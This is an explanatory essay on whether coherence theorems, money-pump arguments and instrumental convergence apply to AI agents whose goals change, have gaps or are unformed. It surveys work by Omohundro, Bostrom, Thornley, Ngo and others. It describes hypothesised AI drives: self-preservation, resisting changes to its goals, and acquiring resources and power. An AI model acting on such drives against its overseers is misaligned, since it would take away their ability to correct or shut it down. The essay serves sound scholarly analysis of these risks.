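# Do coherence and instrumental convergence arguments apply to agents without fixed goals?

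## The two arguments and the agents they may not fit

Coherence arguments and instrumental convergence arguments come from decision theory and AI safety research. People use them to predict how highly capable artificial agents would behave when they don't know the agents' ultimate aims. According to the coherence argument, a capable agent will act as if it were maximising a single measure of value. According to the instrumental convergence argument, it will seek resources, survival and control almost whatever its ultimate aim. Writers usually present the arguments using an agent that has one aim from the start and keeps it, such as a chess-playing robot or a paperclip-making machine.

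Many agents don't have fixed goals. People change their minds about what matters to them, care about different things at work and at home, and sometimes begin a project only because the materials are lying around. Artificial agents may be similar. If so, it is unclear how much of either argument applies to them, and the answer may depend on how their goals fail to be fixed.

### Agents, goals and utility

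*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes artificial agents roughly as AI systems that have goals and beliefs about the external world and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A language model fits this description poorly on its own, but better as part of a larger system that takes an objective from a user, makes a plan, carries it out and revises it as results come in.

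An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. An agent prefers one option to another when it ranks the first above the second. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it can multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest total.

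Suppose an agent has a small workshop and decides each morning what to make from its stock of materials. It gives a finished chair a utility of 10, a finished toolbox 4, and a day when it finishes nothing 0. The only board long enough for a chair has a crack, and the agent thinks the board is equally likely to hold or split. Starting on the chair has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, against a certain 4 for the toolbox, so an expected utility maximiser starts on the chair. If the agent put the chance of a split at 70 per cent, the chair would have an expected utility of 3 and the agent would make the toolbox.

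As Tarsney points out, expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. In this debate, coherence means having preferences that one utility function can represent, whether or not the agent stores that function or calculates with it.

### The coherence argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent whose preferences no single utility function can represent is liable to follow dominated strategies, meaning courses of action that leave it worse off, by its own preferences, than another course it could have taken.
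2. Sufficiently advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies.
3. So a single utility function can represent the preferences of any sufficiently advanced agent, and the agent will behave as an expected utility maximiser.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk transcript, gives an early version of this reasoning. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere they like better. A rival who sold them each leg would have a money pump, a series of trades that the person finds acceptable but that ends in a sure loss for them. For the second premise, Omohundro pointed to pressure from outside and from within. Economic competitors and natural selection punish only the weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI inspecting its own design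 would consider every possible weakness, and would have an incentive to remove them all if that did not take too many resources.

An early critique, *AI prediction case study 5*, objects that the underlying theorem shows only that other agents or the environment could exploit an incoherent agent, which does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser.

The assumption of fixed goals comes in with the phrase "by its own preferences". Suppose a traveller in Chicago prefers New York on Monday and moves there, then prefers Chicago on Tuesday and moves back. The traveller has paid two fares to end up in the same place, but each move was an improvement by the preferences the traveller had that day. Calling the round trip a loss requires picking one set of preferences and applying it to both days.

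The conclusion also requires the agent to compare every pair of options. A utility function assigns each option a number, so an agent with one utility function either prefers one option in a pair or is indifferent between them. An agent that does neither for some pairs does not fit the description. An agent that forms its preferences while choosing does not fit either, because until it has formed them there is no standard by which one strategy could be worse than another.

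### The instrumental convergence argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The systems will try to improve themselves, to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, to protect those functions from modification, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In this account, the system becomes coherent by becoming a utility maximiser, and much of the rest follows from what utility maximisers have reason to do.

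*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the standard statement of the claim, called the instrumental convergence thesis. Achieving certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Most of these are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Later theorists have tried to make the claim precise, most prominently Alexander Turner and colleagues, with a formal measure they call POWER.

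Bostrom's version assumes less about the agent than Omohundro's. It requires skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, but not a utility function, so refuting the coherence argument is not enough to refute Bostrom's. Bostrom also doubts that agents have any strong general reason to remove every incoherence from their beliefs, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by keeping some.

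The thesis also does not assume that agents have a special desire for resources. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of airline passengers, who buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. The entry also limits the thesis to a claim about what most goals would imply by default. The idea is appealing in the workshop example because the agent will do better with more timber and a sharper saw, and worse if somebody switches it off, whether it is making chairs or boats.

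Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the inference in Bostrom's sentence into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad uses the example of a bank robbery to show that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Fears of catastrophe require the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this.

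Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit is also useful for unfixed goals, though Thorstad draws it for another purpose. More timber helps with making chairs, even if no agent cares about chairs for longer than a day, so Goal Realization can hold even when agents' goals are very unstable. Getting from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit requires assuming that an agent has a goal, acts on it, and will still have it when the timber arrives. Thorstad notes in passing that many arguments for this step treat agents as having and optimising goals, often as expected utility maximisers, and that this assumption may not be obvious.

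The assumption is easiest to find in the case for self-preservation. Bostrom reasons that an agent whose goal extends into the future has reason to survive, because it can then help to achieve "its present future-oriented goal". If the workshop agent values chairs now but will value only boats by spring, it will make no chairs in spring even if it survives, so this reason to survive lasts only as long as the goal does.

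Bostrom and Omohundro argue that goals tend to be stable, rather than assuming it. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to preserve them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines someone trying to add checkers to a chess robot's goals. The robot resists because playing checkers would mean playing less chess. But this reasoning starts with an agent that already has a goal, so it does not cover a robot that has yet to acquire one. Some philosophers reject it even for agents that do have goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

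Formal treatments build the assumption of fixed goals into their definitions. In Tarsney's model, the agent faces a branching tree of choices and chance events. The value of reaching any point in the tree is the highest expected utility available from there, assuming the agent keeps maximising the same utility function. A position with many options is attractive because the agent will later choose among them using its current utility function.

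These models represent an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goals, which is different from the agent itself being unsettled about them. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose intrinsic desires we know nothing about. Tarsney represents the same kind of ignorance by drawing a utility function at random. The draw happens once, before the agent does anything, and the agent keeps the result through every choice it faces. A proof about Sia therefore does not automatically carry over to an agent that is unsettled about its own goals.

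### Five ways of lacking fixed goals

An agent's behavior can vary even when its final goals are fixed. If the workshop agent makes chairs when chairs sell and boats when boats sell, it may have one fixed final goal, making money, and changing instrumental goals. Bostrom expects agents to revise their subgoals routinely as they learn, and he applies the argument for goal preservation only to final goals. An agent without fixed goals is one whose final goals are unsettled, which can happen in at least five ways.

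Final goals can change over time. An agent might make chairs for their own sake all winter, but by spring care about boats and have no interest in chairs. In either season it may rank its options perfectly well and work efficiently, but its winter and spring goals conflict. If it sees the change coming, it has some reason in winter to burn the boat plans, though in spring it would have given something up to keep them. Humans go through such changes willingly. Bostrom's example is a person who doesn't much like children but decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

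Goals can also depend on context. The agent may care about toys on wet days and about furniture when a customer is in the shop, and this pattern may hold steady for years. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) treats this as the normal condition of evolved agents: a hungry person eats without restraint, and a less hungry one remembers wanting to lose weight. A defender of coherence could reply by including the weather in the description of each outcome, so that a toy made in the rain has high utility and one made in sunshine has low utility. This keeps a single utility function, but a function that can fit any pattern of behaviour predicts very little. The weather-dependent function also implies that the agent would set wood aside on dry days to make toys on wet ones, which an agent that stops caring about toys in dry weather might never do.

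Alternatively, the agent's preferences may contain gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither, and still prefers neither after one is slightly improved. For example, it might have no preference between a cradle and a violin, and still have none when the cradle is offered with a better varnish. If the agent had been indifferent between the two, the better varnish would have made it prefer the cradle.

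Or the agent may not have chosen its goal yet. Suppose it has not decided tonight what tomorrow's work will be for. By nine in the morning it may have a goal as firm as any chess robot's, but it is harder to say what it has reason to do tonight. It could order more timber in case the work requires it, or it could wait. An undecided agent differs from an agent with a gap because it has not yet compared the options, let alone found that it cannot rank them.

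Finally, the agent may choose its goal to suit the means it already has. If it finds oak boards and brass hinges, it decides to make a chest; if it had found rope and canvas, it would have decided to make a hammock. This is a means-first agent, and scholars of entrepreneurship have studied the human version under the name effectuation. Unlike the undecided agent, which could choose to build a boat on taste alone and then buy the planks, the means-first agent rules out the boat because it has no planks.

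These conditions can occur together. The means-first agent's goals will change whenever its stock does, and it may have a preferential gap between the chest and a bench that would use the same boards. The conditions still need separate treatment, because an argument that fails for one may hold for another. The goal-preservation argument, for example, has an obvious goal to apply to in the agent that will stop caring about chairs by spring, but not in the agent that has not yet decided what to care about.

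### The main positions

Omohundro holds that capable agents will come to act as if their goals were fixed, because they will notice what they lose by being inconsistent and redesign themselves. Critics of the coherence argument, including Tarsney, reply that the threat of sure losses does not force every well-optimised agent to become an expected utility maximiser. Some defenders of instrumental convergence do not need to assume fixed goals, because they argue that power is useful whatever the goal turns out to be. The opposing view is that this argument does not apply to means-first agents, since an agent that fits its goals to its means has less reason to acquire more means. Heylighen rejects the idea that one goal generates all the others, and maintains that intelligent agents have many values that different contexts trigger and must be "flexible and opportunistic". *Questioning Instrumental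 Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3 at successive stages of training, takes a more cautious position. It treats convergence as a conditional thesis and concludes that recent criticism changes what proponents must show by evidence but does not remove the safety concern.

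## The view that capable agents come to act as if their goals were fixed

The case for expecting capable agents to settle on one set of goals combines a theorem with a prediction. The theorem links having a utility function to having preferences that obey four rules, and the prediction is that agents that lose out by breaking the rules will change until they obey them. Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to end up this way, because a system that plans to rewrite itself needs a clear statement of what the changes should achieve. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, explained the mathematics to a general audience and concluded that expected utility is the best default picture of an advanced machine intelligence. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the more modest claim that the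 losses push agents towards coherence, though the push may be weak.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern were working out the theory of games. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B if it either prefers A or is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The four rules, or axioms, are:

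1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can rank every pair, with ties allowed.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. A gamble between the best and the worst can beat the middle option if the odds are good enough, and lose to it if they are bad enough.
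4. Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change the ranking.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function u gives each outcome a number such that

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)u(o),

where the sums run over the outcomes o, and p_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, leaves the ranking as it was.

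An observer could work out the workshop agent's utility of 4 for a toolbox from its choices alone. The observer sets the utility of a chair at 10 and of an idle day at 0, then offers the agent a choice between a certain toolbox and a lottery that gives a chair with probability p and an idle day otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when p is 0.4, the toolbox has a utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Given the other axioms, continuity guarantees that such a p exists, and independence lets the observer use the same utility in more complicated gambles.

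The theorem does not involve time, so an agent could satisfy all four axioms on Monday and again on Tuesday with a different utility function. The theorem also gives an agent no reason to obey the axioms. Defenders of the argument look for that reason in money pumps.

### Paying to go in a circle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers associate to assistant, because the extra prestige is worth slightly less pay, and prefers full to associate for the same reason. But the academic also prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay is large. Starting with the full professorship, the academic pays the dean $20 to switch to the assistant professorship, another $20 to switch to the associate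 professorship, and a third $20 to switch back to the full professorship, and so ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

The dean's scheme fails if the academic knows that three offers are coming and plans ahead. They can see that accepting the second will lead them to accept the third, which would leave them with the full professorship and $60 less. They prefer the assistant post to that, so they take the first swap and stop.

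In Gustafsson's answer, the dean asks for the money at the start. The academic can pay $20 now to keep the full professorship and receive no further offers. If they refuse, the dean offers the associate post, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. An academic who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship for free. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the assistant post over the full professorship. At the offer before that, they would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate post. So the first choice is between the associate post and a full professorship that costs $20, and they prefer the full professorship. Because they look ahead, they pay $20 for a post they could have kept for free.

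A similar money pump exploits agents that violate the independence axiom. Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but most people in a separate group prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function is consistent with both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair played only if a coin lands heads.

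Suppose someone has both, and a switch determines which prize they play for if they win the flip. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the flip, they pay a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If they win the flip, they now face a choice between a certain million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move it back.

Continuity is harder to defend with a money pump, and Gustafsson finds only something close to one. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That looks odd, but the agent never takes a certain loss. Gustafsson thinks a money pump supports completeness, but Thornley (2023) disagrees in *There are no coherence theorems*.

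### When the goal changes between trades

Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant in all of these problems. Suppose instead that an agent wants A on odd days and B on even days, and a dealer will always swap one for the other for 1 unit of money. The agent starts with B. On day one it pays 1 unit for A, and on day two it pays 1 unit to get B back. After ten days of this, it holds B again and is 10 units poorer.

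There is a good case for calling this a loss. The agent's odd-day and even-day rankings disagree about A and B, but both place B with the money above B without it. If only the final position counts, the agent is worse off by both rankings than if it had never traded. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, relies on this kind of shared interest. In its version of Omohundro's circular journey, a traveller pays for three $50 taxi rides around the San Francisco Bay. According to the article, even a collection of "shifting drives and desires" may recognise that it is wasting money and modify itself.

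But the agent may care about what it has each day, in which case its money buys it something. Suppose a day with the good it wants is worth 3 units. Trading every day gives it ten such days, worth 30 units, at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 20. Keeping B throughout gives it five such days, worth 15 units, for free. If each such day is worth only 1.5 units, keeping B is better, with 7.5 units against 5 for trading. Adding up the days also assumes a point of view that the agent may never take, since on day three it may not care whether it gets B on day four.

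An agent that cares on day three about getting B on day four has a fixed goal with dates in it. Grace gives the example of a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are coherent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. An agent whose goal really changes could make the same ten swaps as one with a dated goal, but the two would respond differently to a subscription. If the dealer offered on day one to deliver the right good every morning for 4 units in all, the agent with the dated goal would sign up and save 6 units. The agent whose goal changes would decline, because on day one it wants A and has no reason to arrange for B to replace it.

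With foresight, the agent can avoid the loss here too, without fixing its goals. Suppose it cares only about what it will hold at the end of day ten, and knows how its wants alternate. On day one it can see that it will end up with B whatever it does, so it doesn't waste money on A.

In other cases, an agent loses money because it foresees that its goals will change. Suppose an agent holds A on day one, wants to end up with A, and knows that tomorrow it will pay 1 unit to swap A for B. A locksmith offers to chain A down for half a unit. The agent accepts and ends up with A and half a unit less, although it could have kept A for free by buying no chain and making no swap. It would prefer that free outcome on both days. This is probably the best argument that changing goals are self-defeating, but it does not show which goal the agent should settle on. The agent could have avoided the loss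 by wanting A on both days or B on both days, and it would favor the first remedy on day one and the second on day two. Whether an agent has reason to keep the goals it happens to have is a separate dispute.

nostalgebraist (2022), in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, draws the underlying distinction between consistent preferences and fixed ones. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist had read many posts about whether advanced AI would have consistent preferences, and found that all of them took it for granted that the preferences would stay the same over time. Humans became far more capable than other apes without having fixed goals. The comparison doesn't show that artificial agents will be like humans, but it does show that great capability can develop in a creature whose goals move.

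### Many goals and changing goals

Defenders of coherence have a good reply to a different complaint, that real agents want many things but a utility function describes an agent that wants only one. Omohundro's chess robot might also want to play checkers. It would then need some way to decide which game to play, and a utility function supplies one by weighing the games against each other. Yudkowsky makes the same point with fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three. If she had traded at a consistent rate, an observer could have valued all her fruit in a common unit and called that unit utility.

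Yudkowsky therefore holds that an agent that cares about a thousand things can have a utility function just as easily as one that cares only about paperclips, as long as it trades the thousand things off consistently. In his view, utility is not an extra thing that an agent pursues instead of everything else it wants.

This answers the complaint about plurality, but it doesn't help when preferences change. Suppose Alice makes her first trade in the morning, when she is craving oranges, and the other two in the afternoon, when she no longer likes them. An observer could fit one rate to the morning and another to the afternoon, but no single rate fits the whole day. Adding more kinds of fruit to the function wouldn't fix this, because the weights changed. Adding the time of day has the same drawback as adding the weather did for the workshop agent. The function would describe an Alice who plans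 in the morning for her afternoon tastes, but she made no such plan.

### From a possible loss to an actual correction

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a loss, agents would not necessarily correct themselves. Grace claims only that there is an incentive for coherence. This incentive may lead an agent to reform its own preferences or its makers to reform it, or the agent may lose out to more coherent competitors.

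Grace is partly answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground might want to make exactly those twitches. Grace replies that an agent can be incoherent inside even if its behaviour can be described as coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they originally had for $5. The program may have wanted that exact sequence, but if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and has weighed them differently at each step, it has a reason to change.

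Grace expects such reforms to leave agents' preferences close to what they were. For example, a creature that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as riding a dolphin. She also expects reformed agents to pursue their goals more forcefully, because they waste less. In one of her examples, a company's goals change as it goes through three chief executives with different priorities, and it spends much of its effort starting and cancelling projects.

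AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists what an agent needs if the pressure is to change it from within:

- It can detect the flaw in its preferences, which may be hard if the flaw lies in how many of them fit together.
- It faces a realistic chance of a loss large enough to be worth its attention.
- It treats the loss as a reason to become coherent. It could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it liked every trade along the way.
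- It is able to alter its own preferences.

All of this applies only if the agent cares at least somewhat about later outcomes. An agent that cares only about the current trade has no reason to avoid becoming poorer over time.

The agent that alternates between A and B could easily satisfy most of these conditions. It can count its money, and if it is software it may be able to edit itself. The difficulty is motivation, because it would want to delete its taste for B on odd days and its taste for A on even days. Even with full power over its own preferences, it might keep reversing its own changes.

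Pressure from outside avoids this difficulty. Grace notes that if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better, which gives you a reason to reform the AI even though its preferences are coherent. Competitors don't need to share any standard with the agent either. A rival that started with B and always wanted A would have paid 1 unit in the ten days, leaving it 9 units ahead. If survival depends on money, the rival has the advantage. But such competition only penalises goal changes that cost money, so an agent that could swap A and B for free would be under no such pressure to stop changing its goal.

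It is uncertain how strong these pressures are in practice, and some well-optimised institutions still have the flaw. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards with this weakness run successful companies in competitive markets. Democracies change their governments, and with them their aims, while competing with other states for money and military power. Either the losses are small or the arrangements have benefits that make up for them.

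The losses may be small partly because nobody exploits the agent. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. Coherence also doesn't protect an agent against fraud, threats or a counterparty who knows more about the stock market. The agent might gain more by spending its effort on learning about finance than on removing every inconsistency.

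Full coherence is also hard to compute, because calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world quickly becomes intractable. An agent may also dislike the result of making its preferences coherent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it could break the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A, even though the original agent prefers C.

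Arbital claims that advanced agents will look coherent to humans, because an agent should find it easy to detect and remove any violation of coherence that a human can predict and that does enough damage to matter. It allows exceptions for harmless inconsistencies and for powerful systems whose makers prevent them from modifying themselves. The claim is plausible for the taxi rider. The alternating agent's ten swaps are just as easy to predict, but whether they do any damage depends on the standard used to judge them, so the agent might understand the pattern and leave it alone.

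Optimisation will plausibly still bring agents closer to expected utility maximisation in the situations they meet most often, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. The difference between approximate and complete coherence matters for the instrumental convergence argument. A utility maximiser has reason to seek anything that would help bring about the outcome it favours. According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a system that falls short of coherence can tend to produce an outcome across a range of circumstances without seeking everything that would help produce it.

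## The view that coherence theorems do not reach these agents

Critics have raised three objections to the coherence argument. Shah argues that every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't predict anything about an agent from knowing that it maximises one. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argues that the axioms constrain an agent's preferences only at a single moment, so its preferences can change later without violating them. Thornley, a philosopher, argues that a capable agent need not have complete preferences. Ngo's objection matters most for agents whose goals change, and Thornley's for agents whose preferences are incomplete.

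### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, starts from an agent's policy, meaning the full list of what it would do in every situation. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action the agent could take next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

If a utility function U gives an agent 1 for each step on which it follows its policy and less for any departure, the policy maximises U. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches and for a program that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can money-pump either one. Shah points out that it is hard to see what exploiting the robot would mean, because it doesn't seem to want anything.

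The recipe works because U assigns values to histories and actions. A utility function over snapshots of the world, such as how much timber is in the workshop at noon, would constrain behaviour much more, but no axiom requires an agent to care only about snapshots. Predicting that the agent will protect itself or gather resources therefore requires a further premise about its utility function. Shah finds that premise in Omohundro's account of the drives, which defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish.

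Shah rejects only the step from intelligence alone to goals. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and he leaves open whether people will build goal-directed machines for other reasons. He also expects a system that explicitly stores a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since the function would have to be fairly simple. Grace replies that an agent can be incoherent inside even if some utility function fits its behaviour. This may be correct, but it relies on facts about the agent's internal workings that do not follow from the theorem.

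Utility functions that score actions can also describe useful agents that follow rules. Suppose a bank has a trading program that maximises only profit. The bank could build a second program that scores 1 for copying the first program's trade when that trade would be legal, and 1 for doing nothing when it would be illegal. The second program maximises a utility function and never makes an illegal trade. Chess programs are limited in a different way, because they consider only legal moves. They play far better than any human, but they do not hack the opponent's computer to win.

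A defender of the coherence argument could reply that agents that care only about results will be easier to train and will outcompete the others. For example, a trading firm sees its profits every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The reply could well be right, but it is a forecast about training and markets that the theorems do not support.

### Preferences at a single moment

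The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences between hypothetical lotteries over outcomes, only one of which will ever happen. Arbital's claim that advanced agents will look coherent is instead about the choices an observer sees an agent make over time. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) tries two ways of applying the axioms to such choices.

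One option is to treat each outcome as a complete history of the universe. Then no series of choices can be incoherent, for the reason Shah gives. The traveller who pays for three $50 rides around the San Francisco Bay may value histories that contain a round trip.

The other option is to treat outcomes as momentary states of the world, and to require that one utility function over those states explain every choice the agent makes. The round trip then looks incoherent, but only because the function has to stay the same throughout, and Ngo knows of no coherence theorem that requires this. People sometimes choose to change their values, and blackmail or brain damage can also change those values.

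An agent that cared only about momentary states also could not have some ordinary goals. An author may want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether that has happened, because the records could be missing or false. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. The traveller, too, never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the trip. An observer who calls the trip circular has decided that these differences don't matter, and the axioms do not settle whether they do.

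Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the broad argument, which applies to the agent that wants A on odd days and B on even days. Ngo does not infer that the goals of advanced AI will keep changing, because the goal-preservation argument seems to apply more strongly to more capable systems. If Ngo is right, the case for stable goals depends on that argument and not on the coherence theorems.

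### The completeness axiom and the scratched cradle

Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it links avoiding dominated policies to maximising expected utility, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences.

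Completeness therefore needs its own money pump. That pump is important because Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Let A be a cradle, A− the same cradle with a small scratch, and B a violin. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has a preferential gap between the violin and each cradle. It starts with A. A dealer announces that he will offer B for A and then, if the agent accepts, A− for B. The agent has no preference against either swap. If it makes both, it ends up with the scratched cradle when it could have kept the good one. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would avoid this, because it would prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap.

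Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent refuses A−, the scratched cradle, and keeps the violin. It loses nothing by refusing, since it did not prefer the scratched cradle to the violin.

The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. For the proof, suppose the rule forbade one option and left only another that the agent liked even less. The forbidden option is worse than something the agent turned down earlier, so by transitivity the remaining option is worse than that too. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that every option on this path was worse than one it already had, and would not have taken the path. An agent that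 doesn't know which offers are coming may still lose out, but Thornley attributes the loss to ignorance, not to the gap.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Thornley's essay that whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. But Thornley's rule does give the agent a reason to object. Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's position to saying that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock because a rock has no preferences, and he asked for an example of something a powerful agent would do that was incoherent but not dominated.

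The cradle agent seems to meet this request. It sometimes chooses the good cradle over the violin and sometimes the violin over the good cradle. It does the same with the scratched cradle and the violin, but it always chooses the good cradle over the scratched one. If choosing both ways indicates equal utility, no single utility function produces that pattern, and the agent could still be arbitrarily good at planning. Another commenter objected that such an agent is very close to being an expected utility maximiser. Thornley agreed for an agent with one gap in its preferences, but pointed out that agents can have any number of gaps.

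### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the two-offer pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the dealer may end up only swapping a violin for a cradle. He also thinks a rational agent would avoid the loss, but by refusing the first offer, because accepting it could lead to something worse than A but not to anything the agent prefers to A. He then builds a longer pump that exploits this caution.

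The agent again holds A. The dealer makes up to four offers in exchange for it and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one. In order, they are:

1. A−, the cradle with one scratch
2. A−−, the cradle with two scratches
3. B, the violin
4. B−, the violin with a scratch

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps A. But suppose it reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which it might accept or refuse because it has a gap between A and B−. At the third, it takes B, because refusing could leave it with B− and could not get it anything it prefers to B. At the second, it might take A−− or wait for B. So at the first, it gives up a perfect cradle (A) for a scratched one (A−), because refusing could leave it with A−− and could not get it anything it prefers to A−.

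Under Thornley's rule, the agent cannot take B− at the fourth offer, because it has already turned down B, so it keeps A. At the third offer it can therefore choose freely between taking B and refusing it to end up with A. At the second it cannot take A−−, because it has already turned down A−. So refusing the first offer leads to either A or B. A is better than A−, and B is no worse, so the agent refuses and the money pump fails.

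The disagreement is about whether options that are no longer available should affect a choice. Gustafsson assumes that they should not, and that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that it matters little whether an agent that considers past options is irrational, because a designer needs to know whether a machine can make a plan and stick to it, and it clearly can. This is a strong reply for predicting how artificial agents will behave, since an agent that remembers the options it refused does better by its own preferences than one that forgets them.

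The rule is less useful to an agent whose goals change. Suppose the agent turns down the good cradle on Monday and develops a taste for scratched furniture on Tuesday. The rule forbids the scratched cradle under Monday's preferences but allows it under Tuesday's. Thornley's argument therefore works for agents with stable gaps, and a defense of other agents has to rely on Ngo's point about time.

### Whether the gaps survive

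*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalizes the argument. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if nobody can force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, of its own accord. Under a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable from where it stands, rules out any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point, and picks freely from the rest. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable by following this rule, even when they are uncertain what will happen. The proofs require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. Some of them also assume that the agent's preferences stay stable from one choice to the next.

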